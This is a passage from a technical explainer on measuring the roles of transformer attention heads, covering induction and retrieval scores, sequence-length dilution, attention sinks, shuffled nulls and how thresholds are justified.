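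The score also doesn't measure what the head does with the information it attends to. In some of their larger models, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that scored well on prefix matching but whose output favoured tokens other than the attended one, so they are not induction heads under the full definition. Crosbie and Shutova call the score a proxy, because confirming that a head is a true induction head requires examining its mechanism. They still consider it sufficient for their analysis, arguing that high scores specifically indicate induction heads.

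### The retrieval score

Some attention heads copy information from distant parts of a long text. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) look for these heads in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. They hide a short answer, called the needle, in a long unrelated text and ask the model a question that the needle answers. A head gets credit for a needle token if its largest attention weight is on that token inside the needle when the model generates the same token.

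retrieval score = (needle tokens that the head copies) / (tokens in the needle)

Suppose the needle is "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day", with one token per word, and the model repeats it correctly. If the head's largest weight is on the matching word at seven of the ten steps, and on the start of the text at the other three, the score is 0.7. Wu and colleagues average the score over about 600 tests per model, covering three sets of questions, 20 text lengths and ten needle positions. In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) use the same score on newer models, including Llama-3.1 and Qwen3.

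An average of 0.5 could mean that a head copies half of every needle, or that it copies whole needles in half of the tests. To separate these cases, Wu and colleagues also report the share of tests in which a head copies at least one token. That share would be 100% in the first case and 50% in the second.

The score depends on the model's answer as well as on the head. If the model gives a wrong answer with no words from the needle, every head scores 0 on that test, even one that attended to the needle throughout. A head also gets no credit for finding information that the model then paraphrases. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* and propose an alternative that needs no generated answer. For each token in the question, they add up the head's attention weights on the relevant passages, then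 average over the tokens. If a head puts 0.3 of its attention on the relevant passage for one token of a two-token question and 0.5 for the other, its score is 0.4.

In one version of Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of the top 32 heads under this score were also in the top 32 under the original. The model has 1,024 heads, so chance alone would give an overlap of about one. The two scores are therefore related but pick out mostly different heads. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the artificial needle test with questions about realistic long texts, so the change in formula may not explain all of the difference.

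### How the four scores compare

| Score | Does it use the size of the weights? | Does it correct for the number of target tokens? | Does it need outside tools? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest-weight share | No, only which weight is largest | No | A parser, for syntactic roles |
| Sieve bias | Yes | Yes, by averaging over the sieve | A parser, for syntactic roles |
| Prefix matching | Yes | Two copies give one target per token; with more copies, it depends on the version | No |
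| Retrieval | No, only which weight is largest | No, it divides by the length of the needle | No, but the model has to produce the answer |

Scores that use only the largest weight can change abruptly. In the ten-token example, "cat" has the largest weight, at 0.30, and the separator has 0.25. If 0.05 of the attention moved from "cat" to the separator, a hit would become a miss, unless the researcher excluded marker tokens. The same shift would lower the sieve bias for the subject role only from 3.0 to 2.5.

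Sieve bias accounts for the number of target tokens because a head is more likely to hit a larger sieve by chance. If a head's largest weight fell on one of the ten tokens at random, it would hit a one-token sieve 10% of the time and the five-token local sieve 50% of the time, but its sieve bias would average 1 in both cases. However, this correction can hide a narrower role. In the example, the delimiter sieve scores 1.5 but the separator alone scores 2.5, because the start marker lowers the average. Pande and colleagues therefore also tested the two markers as separate roles.

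Parser errors can raise or lower a score. Suppose a head finds the true subject in 80 of 100 sentences, and the parser marks the wrong word in 10 of the 100. If the head is right in 8 of those 10 and never picks the parser's wrong word, its measured share is 72%. But if the head makes the same mistake as the parser in all 10, perhaps because both tend to pick the nearest noun, its measured share is 90%. Hand-marked text, such as Clark and colleagues used, avoids parser errors but limits the population to text that linguists have annotated.

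## How sequence length and normalisation distort attention scores

Softmax divides a fixed total of 1 among all the tokens that a head can attend to. A head that applies the same rule to a short sentence and a long one can therefore produce different attention weights. As a sequence gets longer, some role scores built from those weights fall and others rise.

### Dilution

If a head has no preference, all n tokens have the same pre-softmax score and each receives a weight of 1/n, which is 0.10 for ten tokens and 0.01 for 100. Now suppose that one token, the target, has a score g points above all the others, which are tied. The softmax formula then reduces to:

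weight on the target = exp(g) / [exp(g) + n − 1]

Every extra token adds 1 to the denominator and nothing to the numerator. With g = 3, exp(g) is 20.1, and the results are:

| Tokens | Weight under even attention | Weight on the target | Sieve bias score for the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.69 | 6.9 |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.51 | 10.3 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.29 | 14.5 |
| 128 | 0.008 | 0.14 | 17.5 |
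| 512 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 19.4 |

The head's preference is the same in every row, but the weight falls by a factor of 18, while the sieve bias score almost triples and approaches 20.1. With a cut-off of 0.3 on the raw weight, this head would pass at 20 tokens and fail at 50. With a cut-off of 10 on the sieve bias score, it would fail at 10 tokens and pass at 20. To keep half of the attention on the target, g would have to rise from 2.9 at 20 tokens to 4.8 at 128.

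Real scores are not tied. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, derive a decay law that doesn't need ties:

weight on the target = 1 / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

Here r is the average of exp(other token's score − target's score) over the other tokens. If the other tokens all have the same score, r equals exp(−g) and the law becomes the formula above. Each added token adds a positive term to the denominator, so the target's weight falls if the existing scores stay the same.

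They tested the law on transformers with a single head, trained to copy the token one, two or three places before the last. Training sequences had 8 to 16 tokens and test sequences had up to 48. The models used rotary position encoding, which makes the effect of position depend only on the distance between two tokens, so a preference learned on short sequences carries over to longer ones. In every run and at every length, the head's average attention peaked at the correct distance, but the peak became lower as the sequences got longer.

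If r stays constant, 1/weight rises linearly with n. In the experiments, a straight line explained 91% to 94% of the variation in 1/weight. For the three-place task, the fitted line gives a weight of 0.90 at 12 tokens and 0.69 at 48. This fall does not show that the head lost its preference for that position. Dilution can still affect the output. On the one-place task, accuracy fell from 100% at 12 tokens to 83% at 48.

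Dilution was also slower in wider models, so a correction fitted to one model may not suit another. The sequences consisted of random tokens, whereas a longer passage of ordinary text may contain more words that resemble the target, such as other nouns that could be the subject. These would raise r and dilute the weight faster.

Attention in an untrained network also depends on sequence length. Richter and Wattenhofer (2020) point out in *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage* that the pre-softmax scores in a newly initialised transformer are normally close to 0. With n tokens, each weight is then close to 1/n, and the head outputs roughly the average of the value vectors. If the values are independent, the standard deviation of their average shrinks with the square root of n, so the output varies half as much with 64 tokens as with 16. An untrained baseline therefore has to receive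 sequences of the same lengths as the trained network.

In models that write text from left to right, the number of available tokens also changes within a sequence. The fifth token can attend to five tokens and the hundredth to 100, so a head that attends evenly gives the previous token a weight of 0.20 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. Using the full sequence length to compute the sieve bias score therefore causes a serious error. In a 100-token sequence, a head that attends evenly gives the previous token an average weight of 0.042. Multiplying by 100 gives a score of 4.2, so a head with no preference would pass a threshold of 3. Counting only the tokens that the head can attend to gives the correct score of 1. BERT doesn't have this problem because it attends in both directions.

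### What a sieve bias score of 3 requires

Since all the weights from a token sum to 1, the average weight over n tokens is always 1/n. If a share A of the attention goes to a sieve of s tokens, the average weight on the sieve is A/s. The score therefore simplifies to:

sieve bias = (A/s) / (1/n) = A × n / s

The ceiling of n/s follows because A cannot exceed 1. Rearranging the formula gives the share of attention that a head needs for a score of 3, the threshold that Pande and colleagues used:

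| Tokens in the sieve | n = 10 | n = 20 | n = 50 | n = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (for example, the subject) | 30% | 15% | 6% | 2.3% |
| 2 (for example, two marker tokens) | 60% | 30% | 12% | 4.7% |
| 5 (the local role) | Impossible | 75% | 30% | 11.7% |

A head that always gives two marker tokens a total of 10% of its attention scores 1.0 at 20 tokens, the same as even attention, and 6.4 at 128 tokens. In a population with equal numbers of both lengths, its mean score is 3.7. It would pass the threshold even though it shows no preference for the markers in the shorter half of the inputs.

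The score of 6.4 is correct, because 10% is 6.4 times an even share at that length. But the mean now depends on the mix of lengths as well as on the head, so a role can appear or disappear when a researcher switches to a collection with longer sentences. Roles with a sieve of fixed size are the most affected. The number of markers doesn't grow with sentence length, so heads pass the test for the delimiter role more easily on longer inputs. The block sieve grows with the input, which largely cancels the effect. Pande and colleagues found the delimiter role in 73% of BERT's heads on average across their four tasks, and how that figure compares with those for other roles depends partly on whether each role's sieve grows with the input.

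Length also affects how far the score departs from Pande and colleagues' description of it as a comparison with tokens outside the sieve. With a five-token sieve and a score of 3, the average weight inside the sieve is 33 times the average outside it when the sequence has 16 tokens, 9 times at 20 tokens and 3.3 times at 128. In their blog post, they instead describe an example score as a multiple of uniform attention, which matches the formula.

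#### The block heads that should not exist

The block heads that Pande and colleagues report at a threshold of 3 conflict with the average of about 2 for a perfect block head. They give one score per input but don't state how they combine the scores from its tokens, so another method might explain the result. Suppose the sentences have a and b tokens, with n = a + b. Leaving out the markers, a perfect block head would get these scores:

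| Way of combining the tokens | Formula | 25 and 25 tokens | 10 and 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Average all weights within sentences, then divide by the average of all weights | n² / (a² + b²) | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Average within each sentence, then average the two results | n² / (2ab) | 2.0 | 3.1 |

Only the last method can give a value above 3, and only if one sentence is more than 3.7 times as long as the other. A short question paired with a long passage could meet that condition. However, the paper also reports block heads in every layer on a paraphrase task, where the two sentences usually have similar lengths.

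The token count more likely included padding. If the software padded every input to 128 tokens, a perfect block head would score 2 × 128 / 50 = 5.1 on an input with 50 real tokens. But a head that spread its attention evenly over those 50 tokens would score 128 / 50 = 2.6 for every role, and with 42 real tokens or fewer it would pass the threshold of 3. The paper doesn't mention padding, so this is only a possible explanation. Anyone who reuses the score can check by giving the code an even attention map, which should score 1 for every role at every length.

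### Chance levels in short contexts

High weights are more common by chance when there are few tokens to attend to. Aoyama and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained small language models with context sizes (the maximum number of tokens a model can process at once) from 4 to 2,048. With contexts of 4, 8 and 16 tokens, the prefix-matching scores were fairly high but stayed roughly flat throughout training. Attention spread evenly over four tokens already gives the correct token a weight of 0.25.

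To find out what counts as more than chance, they simulated random attention by drawing the weights from a uniform Dirichlet distribution, in which every way of dividing a total of 1 among the tokens is equally likely. They then looked for the value that random attention would exceed only 1% of the time.

| Context size | Average weight under random attention | 1% cut-off from the simulation |
|---|---|---|
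| 4 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.35 |
| 16 | 0.0625 | 0.16 |

A score of 0.5 would therefore be unremarkable with a context of 4 but far above chance with a context of 16. Aoyama and colleagues concluded from these cut-offs that induction heads did not form at any of the three sizes. The flat curves support this, because the score rises abruptly when induction heads form in larger contexts. The cut-off of 0.72 alone would be weak evidence that induction heads were absent, since a head with a moderate induction score of 0.6 would also fall below it.

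Under the same model of chance, the probability that a given one of n weights exceeds x is exactly (1 − x)^(n − 1), which gives 1% cut-offs of 0.78, 0.48 and 0.26. The published values are lower, probably because the prefix-matching score averages the weights from several tokens, and an average is less likely to be extreme than a single weight. Repeating the calculation for an average over the second copy of the random tokens gives about 0.68, 0.34 and 0.16, which is close to the published values. A chance level has to be calculated with the same averaging as the score, or the threshold will be too high or too low.

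### Entropy

Researchers often use entropy to measure how widely a head spreads its attention:

entropy = −[w₁ log₂ w₁ + w₂ log₂ w₂ + … + wₙ log₂ wₙ]

Here w₁ to wₙ are the attention weights from one token, and the entropy is in bits. A head that divides its attention equally among four tokens has an entropy of 2 bits. The maximum for n tokens is log₂ n, which a head reaches when it attends to all of them equally. If a researcher calls a head "broad" when its entropy is at least 3 bits, no head can qualify with fewer than 8 tokens, because log₂ 8 = 3. In a model that writes from left to right, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so no head can qualify at the first seven tokens of a sequence.

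Dividing the entropy by log₂ n scales it to between 0 and 1, so its maximum no longer changes with n, but the result still depends on sequence length. The table compares a head that always divides its attention equally among four tokens with the earlier head, which gives one token a fixed advantage of 3.

| Tokens | Four-token head: bits | Four-token head: share of maximum | Fixed-advantage head: bits | Fixed-advantage head: share of maximum |
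|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.60 | 1.9 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.46 | 3.1 | 0.71 |
| 128 | 2.0 | 0.29 | 6.6 | 0.94 |

The two heads look about equally focused at ten tokens. At 128, one looks narrow and the other almost even, although neither has changed its rule. If the claim is about how many tokens a head attends to, 2 raised to the power of the entropy is a more direct measure. It gives 4 tokens for the first head at every length, and 3.7, 8.4 and 98 for the second, which correctly reflects how dilution spreads the second head's attention.

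### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a lot of attention regardless of the input's content. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) averaged the attention weight on the first token over all tokens in a sequence, and counted a head as having a sink if the average was above 0.3. On natural text, 99% of the heads in Llama-3-8B met this definition, as did 77% in GPT-2 XL.

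This measure depends on length too. The share of heads with a sink tended to fall as sequences became longer, so Gu and colleagues fixed the length at 64 tokens for fair comparisons. Very short sequences would inflate the share. The first token can attend only to itself, the second to two tokens, and so on, so under even attention the average weight on the first of T tokens is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T) / T. This is 0.07 for 64 tokens but 0.31 for nine, which is enough to count as a sink.

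A head can put large weights on the sink and still collect little information from it. In Llama-3-8B, the first token's value vector is much smaller than other tokens', so the sink adds little to the head's output. Gu and colleagues compare the sink to a bias that stores surplus attention. They trained models with sigmoid attention, which scores each token separately and doesn't force the weights to sum to 1. No sinks appeared in models of up to a billion parameters, which suggests that sinks arise at least partly because softmax makes a head distribute a fixed total of attention.

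When Gu and colleagues replaced natural text with random tokens, 91% of the heads in Llama-3-8B still had an attention sink. Sinks can therefore lower prefix-matching scores, which are also measured on random tokens. When the input was one token repeated 64 times, no head in that model had a sink, because all the copies have the same internal vectors and share the attention that the first token would otherwise receive.

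Comparisons between models need similar care. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter language model and measured the share of heads with a sink. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Version | Perplexity | Heads with a sink |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% |
| Trained on twice as much text | 9.5 | 63.3% |
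| Trained only on predictions with at least 1,024 tokens of context | 10.1 | 13.0% |
| Learned gate that scales each head's output | 10.1 | 6.4% |

Three of these versions predict text equally well but differ widely in their sinks. If heads in two of them had the same preference among ordinary words, the version with the stronger sink would still have smaller weights on those words, so a raw threshold such as 0.3 would favour the version with the weaker sink. Sun and colleagues interpret sinks as a substitute for a gate. A head can reduce its contribution by attending to a token that adds little, but this is less necessary when the model can scale the head's output directly.

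Sinks can also make attention look as if it tracks a grammatical role. If a left-to-right model processes "Dogs chase cats" without a start marker, the subject is the first token, so a large weight from "chase" to "Dogs" may have nothing to do with grammar. Sun and colleagues found that, in seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of the vocabulary developed the extreme internal values associated with sinks when placed first. Adding a start marker or an unrelated sentence before "Dogs" would show whether the weight depends on grammar or position. Periods and line breaks can also act as sinks, so the added text should not end in a way that creates another sink next to the subject.

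### Dropping the sink and renormalising

Many researchers remove special tokens from the calculation and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1. Pande and colleagues note that some studies of BERT ignore both kinds of special token, while others treat attention to them as a role that a head can have. The choice changes every other score, because rescaling divides each remaining weight by 1 − D, where D is the total weight of the removed tokens.

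In the earlier ten-token example, the head put 0.30 of its attention from "chased" on the subject "cat" and 0.30 on the two markers combined. Dropping the markers leaves eight words with a total weight of 0.70.

| Role | Sieve bias with markers | Sieve bias without markers |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic (subject) | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Local | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Block | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Delimiter | 1.5 | Undefined |

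The subject role now passes a threshold of 3, which it previously only equalled. The change can be much larger when the sink is strong. Take two heads that process a 50-token sentence:

| | Weight on the first token | Weight on the subject | Subject's weight after dropping the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head P | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Head Q | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

Before rescaling, head Q gives the subject nine times as much attention as head P, but afterwards their scores are identical. The raw weight measures the share of a head's total attention that goes to the subject, while the rescaled weight measures the subject's share of the attention that doesn't go to the sink. Either can be the right role score, but "this head attends to subjects" misleadingly describes head P unless the researcher also reports that 90% of its attention goes elsewhere.

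Rescaling also gives tokens with almost no attention left outside the sink the same influence on the average as other tokens. Suppose a head gives 0.98 to the sink and 0.015 to the subject from one verb, and nothing to the sink and 0.20 to the subject from another. The rescaled weights are 0.015 / 0.02 = 0.75 and 0.20, which average 0.475. If the researcher adds up the weights before dividing, the result is (0.015 + 0.20) / (0.02 + 1.00) = 0.21. The average of 0.475 depends heavily on how the head divided 2% of its attention from one verb. Adding first avoids this, but gives less influence to tokens that attend mostly to the sink.

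### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to use sequences of the same length, as Gu and colleagues did. In a left-to-right model, the token whose attention is measured should also be at the same position in every sequence, because its position determines how many tokens it can attend to. Fixing the length narrows the claim, since a result for 64-token passages doesn't establish a component's role in shorter or longer ones. Cutting text to length can also separate a verb from its subject.

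Stratifying by length keeps the wider population. A researcher could divide sentences into bands, such as 10 to 19 tokens and 20 to 39, and report a score for each. If the role holds in every band, a change in the mix of lengths is unlikely to overturn it. This approach needs more data, because splitting 1,000 sequences evenly among five bands leaves 200 in each and makes the margins of error about 2.2 times as wide. The researcher can combine the scores into one figure by weighting each band by its frequency in the population, but that figure will again depend on the mix of lengths.

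#### Odds ratios

An odds ratio removes the effect of dilution from the score itself. It compares the odds of attending to the sieve with the odds under even attention:

odds ratio = [A / (1 − A)] / [s / (n − s)]

The odds ratio equals the average weight inside the sieve divided by the average weight outside it, the comparison Pande and colleagues described. For the earlier head with a fixed advantage of 3, the odds ratio is 20.1 at every length. In the three-place task of Singh and colleagues, the fitted decay law implies an odds ratio of about 104 at both 12 and 48 tokens, although the weight falls from 0.90 to 0.69.

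The method works because the ratio between two attention weights depends only on the difference between their pre-softmax scores. Adding other tokens changes both weights by the same factor. But the odds ratio compares the target with an average of the other tokens, so it stays constant only if the added tokens have scores similar to those already there. If longer sentences contain more plausible subjects, the odds ratio will still fall.

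The odds ratio also has no upper limit. Raising A from 0.98 to 0.99 roughly doubles it, so a few inputs with very sharp attention can dominate the mean. Taking the logarithm before averaging reduces their influence, but the logarithm is undefined when A is exactly 0 or 1. A sink among the other tokens lowers the odds ratio. In the ten-token example, the ratio for "cat" is 3.9 with the markers and 5.3 without them. The researcher therefore still has to decide whether to include the sink. If they exclude it, rescaling the remaining weights doesn't change the ratio.

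#### Ranks

Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so ranking the tokens by weight avoids its rescaling. Dropping the sink also leaves the order of the other tokens unchanged. The simplest test is whether the target has the largest weight, but among n tokens this happens by chance with probability 1/n, which falls as the sequence gets longer. A percentile rank, the share of other tokens with a smaller weight than the target, is easier to compare across lengths because it averages 50% by chance at any length if there are no ties.

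Like the largest-weight share, ranks don't show how large the preference is. High percentiles can also be misleading in long texts. In a 1,000-token passage, a target that ranks 50th is ahead of 95% of the other tokens but may receive hardly any attention.

#### Length-specific chance levels

The last option is to keep the original score and compute its chance level separately for each length, as Aoyama and colleagues did. This works for any score, including entropy and the sink measure. A researcher can then report how often random attention at the same length would produce a score as high as the observed one.

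However, the result depends on the model of chance. A uniform Dirichlet distribution often produces uneven weights, while an untrained transformer produces nearly even ones, so the same head can be unremarkable by the first standard and far above chance by the second. Neither reproduces a trained head that sends 90% of its attention to a sink.

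## Choosing the comparison and the threshold

A sieve bias score of 8 is evidence that a head has a role only if heads without the role would score lower. A researcher therefore needs a comparison, which shows what score to expect without the role, and a threshold, which sets how high the score must be before the head gets the label. A head can score clearly above chance and still perform too little of the role to justify the label.

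### Uniform attention and background frequency

The sieve bias score already includes a comparison with uniform attention, which scores 1 for every role. Background frequency is the equivalent baseline for a whole collection. If 2% of all token pairs link a verb to its subject, a head that picked pairs at random would pick one of these 2% of the time.

Both comparisons are easy to beat because trained heads rarely spread their attention evenly. Suppose that in 20-token sentences, the subject comes immediately before the verb 40% of the time. A head that gives all its attention to the previous token scores 20 on those sentences and 0 on the rest, so its mean sieve bias for the subject role is 0.4 × 20 = 8. On average, it gives subjects eight times an even share of attention without any sensitivity to grammar. A fixed-distance rule, such as the one Clark and colleagues used, is a better comparison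 here. The rule "pick the previous token" finds the subject exactly as often as this head does, so the head does no better than the rule.

### Strong attention in protein models

In *BERTology Meets Biology*, Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020) compared attention with a background frequency and with a null model, a randomised version that shows what scores arise when a component lacks the claimed role. They studied five transformers trained on proteins, which are chains of amino acids, with each amino acid treated as a token. The models learned from the sequences alone, with no information about how proteins fold.

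Folding brings distant parts of a chain together. The researchers counted two amino acids as a contact if they were within 8 angstroms (0.8 nanometres) of each other but at least six positions apart in the chain. They ran 5,000 proteins through each model and kept only the attention weights above 0.3:

share on contacts = (weights above 0.3 that link a contact pair) / (all weights above 0.3)

The analysis excluded attention to marker tokens and any head with fewer than 100 strong weights. In TapeBert, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, the best head put 44.7% of its strong weights on contacts. Only 1.3% of all pairs in the data were contacts, so the head's share was 34 times the background frequency. In the other four models, the best head's share was between 44.5% and 63.2%.

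They checked these results against chance with a two-proportion z-test, which divides the difference between two proportions by its standard error, the typical size of the difference that chance alone would produce. They also used a stricter significance level because they were picking the best of many heads. The p-value was below 0.00001 for the ten best heads in each model.

A head could reach a p-value that small with far less than 44.7% of its strong weights on contacts. With 10,000 strong weights, a head in TapeBert would pass a one-tailed test at the corrected 0.05 level with only 1.7% of them on contacts. The size of the gap is therefore much better evidence of specialisation than the p-value. The test also treats every pair of amino acids as an independent draw, although pairs in the same protein are related. The minimum of 100 strong weights doesn't solve this, because all 100 could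 come from one protein. Using the protein as the sampling unit would widen the margins of error, but probably not enough to cover a 34-fold gap unless the head's strong weights came from very few proteins.

#### Why untrained networks gave no usable null

Vig and colleagues first tried two null models, a network with random weights and one trained on proteins whose amino acids were in random order. Neither produced any attention weights above 0.3, so computing the score would have meant dividing by 0. They took this as a sign that strong attention weights don't arise by chance, but they couldn't tell from it whether strong attention weights land on contacts by chance.

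The cut-off of 0.3 caused the problem. The paper also defines a score without a cut-off, which divides the attention on contacts by the total attention. This score could be computed for an untrained network, but it would again be roughly the background frequency because the network's attention is nearly uniform.

The researchers therefore shuffled the trained model's attention weights at random, separately for each token in each head. For example, the weights 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.0 might become 0.2, 0.0, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. This keeps the attention as sharp as before but makes its targets random.

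They used the same null for heads that attend to one kind of amino acid. The table gives four of the 20 results for TapeBert, as percentages of strong weights.

| Amino acid | Background frequency | Best head | Best head after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proline | 4.6% | 98.3% | 7.6% |
| Tryptophan | 1.3% | 68.1% | 3.0% |
| Glutamic acid | 6.9% | 16.2% | 11.8% |
| Glutamine | 3.8% | 7.1% | 9.2% |

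All four heads beat the background frequency with a p-value below 0.00001. But for glutamine, the best shuffled head scored higher than the best real one. The shuffled figure is the highest of up to 144 heads, and percentages vary a lot among heads with few strong weights. By chance, a head with 100 strong weights would usually put between 1 and 8 of them on glutamine, so the best of many such heads could easily reach 9%. A researcher who reports the best head should compare it with the best shuffled head, not with the average.

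Shuffling also removes any preference for certain positions, which makes the null too easy to reject. Contacts are at least six positions apart, so a head can't score well just by attending to its neighbours, but one that always attended eight positions back could if contacts were especially common at that distance. A stricter null would score a head's attention in one protein against the contacts of another protein of the same length. This would preserve the head's positional preferences and remove only the link between its attention and the protein's structure.

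### Leaving the first token out of the shuffle

A shuffle can also go wrong when a head has an attention sink, because shuffling may move the sink's large weight onto an ordinary token. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) uses a shuffle that avoids this. They aim to steer a model towards a concept, such as a fear of marriage, by changing its internal values. To find suitable layers, they put an instruction about the concept at the start of a prompt and test whether a token near the end gives the instruction unusually high attention.

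For each head, they add up the token's attention weights on the instruction. They then shuffle the token's weights 500 times, leaving out the first token and the token's attention to itself. The p-value is the fraction of shuffles in which the instruction receives at least as much attention as it really did, and the significance level is 0.01. Suppose the weights are:

| First token | Instruction, word 1 | Instruction, word 2 | Other word 1 | Other word 2 | Other word 3 | Itself |
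|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The two instruction words receive a total weight of 0.25. The shuffle covers five tokens, so any of ten pairs of weights could be assigned to those words. Only the original pair adds up to 0.25 or more, so the p-value is 1/10 = 0.10. If the shuffle included the first token, the sink with a weight of 0.60, there would be 15 pairs. The five pairs containing that weight would also reach 0.25, so the p-value would rise to 6/15 = 0.40, hiding the head's preference for the instruction.

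The observed total has to exclude the first token too. If a researcher counted that token as part of the instruction but left it out of the shuffle, the observed total would be 0.85 and no shuffle could exceed 0.25. Every head with a strong sink would then seem to attend to the instruction.

Davarmanesh and colleagues average the results over heads and prompts to give each layer a score, which would be about 1% if no head had a preference. In two Llama models, steering the highest-scoring layers succeeded for many more of 25 test concepts than steering the lowest-scoring ones. This result supports using the test to rank layers, but it is weaker evidence that the heads respond to the concept. The instruction always comes near the start of the prompt, so a head that attends more to early text would pass with any instruction. Repeating the test with a neutral instruction of the same length would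 distinguish between these explanations.

### Comparing with random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects reports of plausible explanations for networks with random weights. They include maps of which parts of an image matter to a classifier, features that look interpretable, and whole circuits. The paper proposes a test that works for any of these methods. The researcher applies the same method to many randomised copies of the network and calculates:

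p-value = (1 + random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (1 + random networks)

The added 1 keeps the p-value above 0, which would be too strong a conclusion from a limited number of random networks. With the 20 random networks the paper used, the smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or 0.048. A result can reach the 0.05 level only if the real network beats all 20, and even then it can't stay significant after a correction for testing several layers. Dividing 0.05 by 12 layers, for example, would require at least 239 random networks.

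The paper applied the test to probes, simple models trained to read a property from a network's internal values. At every layer of BERT, probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing, but the test could not distinguish any layer from the random networks. If the cut-off was 0.05, at least one random network must have matched BERT at each layer. This is plausible because a random network still passes on some information about which words a review contains. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, beat the random networks only in the middle layers.

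In a third test, on the geographical location of places, the researchers randomised the layers of a Pythia model but kept its trained token vectors, which already held some information about location. The trained model's final layers still did better than this null, which is evidence that the layers add information of their own.

Comparison with random networks is a weaker test for attention scores than for probes. Random networks have nearly uniform attention and no attention sinks, so almost any trained head will differ from an untrained one. In one of the models Gu and colleagues trained, sinks appeared only after 1,000 to 2,000 training steps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself describes ruling out random networks as a very low bar.

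The comparisons differ in what they leave unexplained.

| Comparison | What a head shows by beating it | What could still explain the score |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform attention or background frequency | It favours the target over an average token | A preference for certain positions |
| Shuffled weights | Its large weights land on the target more often than random placement would | A preference for certain positions |
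| Untrained network | Training produced the pattern | Any other habit that training produces |
| Fixed-distance rule | It does more than attend to one position | Another role with the same targets |

The most useful comparison preserves the most likely rival explanation. For a larger component such as a circuit, the natural comparison is a random circuit of the same size.

### Where thresholds come from

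A comparison shows what to expect by chance, but the threshold needs its own justification. Researchers usually justify it by citing convention, the distribution of the data, a null model, an effect on the network's behaviour, or a commitment made before the analysis.

#### A convention for attention sinks

Gu and colleagues chose their cut-off of 0.3 after plotting the share of heads with a sink against sequence length for several thresholds. They wanted a strict definition that was not too sensitive to length, and they state that there is no principled way to find an optimal threshold.

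Later researchers have adopted the threshold of 0.3. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, use it because Gu and colleagues did, and confirm that their findings also hold at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. A shared threshold makes studies easier to compare if they also share the rest of the method. For example, at 0.3, about 98% of the heads in one Mistral model had a sink on the first token when the input began with a start marker, but only 3% did without it. The result at any fixed threshold also depends on sequence length, so Kiya and colleagues call for measures that take length into account.

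#### The cut-off for retrieval heads

Wu and colleagues call a head a retrieval head if its retrieval score is above 0.1, meaning it copies more than 10% of the hidden answer on average. Across the models they tested, 45% to 73% of heads scored exactly 0, and another 25% to 52% scored between 0 and 0.1. Only 3% to 6% scored higher, but the paper doesn't show a natural gap in the scores at 0.1.

They also tested whether the heads affect behaviour, using new hidden answers that they hadn't used to find the heads. Disabling the 50 top-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, cut every model's retrieval score to below 50 out of 100. Disabling the same number of random heads did much less damage. This is good evidence that the strongest heads matter, but it doesn't justify the 0.1 cut-off, because the strongest heads could account for nearly all of the effect. Partial answers typically began to appear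 when the researchers disabled heads with scores above 0.4. A direct test of the cut-off would compare the effect of disabling heads that score just above 0.1 with that of disabling the same number that score just below it.

Zhang and colleagues take the heads with the highest scores instead of setting a cut-off. This fixes the number of heads, which makes methods easier to compare. But some heads will rank highest even in a network where no head retrieves anything, so being in the top 32 doesn't establish that a head does retrieval.

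#### A quantile of a null model

Another option is to set the threshold so that only a small share of randomised heads, such as 1%, exceed it. Aoyama and colleagues did this for each context size. In the glutamine example, the best shuffled head scored 9.2%, so the real head would fail any threshold set above that score.

This kind of threshold controls how often a head without the role passes by luck, if the null model is realistic. It doesn't ensure that the preference is large. Averages over many inputs vary little, so with enough data the threshold will be only slightly above chance. A head that gives subjects 1.1 times an even share of attention could then pass. A researcher who thinks a role requires more than this also has to set a minimum size for the preference.

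### Was a threshold of 3 justified?

Pande and colleagues give two reasons for their sieve bias threshold of 3. The first is their subjective judgment that three times the attention is a clear preference, although they say a threshold of 2 would also be reasonable. The second is that the mean of the pooled scores for all heads, tasks and roles was about 2.8, which they rounded up to 3.

They therefore set the threshold using the same data they then judged with it. A threshold set this way can fit random quirks of the sample, but that risk is small here, because 144 heads, four roles, four tasks and 1,000 sequences give about 2.3 million scores, and chance hardly affects the average of so many. A more serious problem is that whether a head passes the threshold depends on how the other heads score. If every head in a network scored exactly 10 for every role, the same rule would set the threshold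 at 11, and no head would count as having a role.

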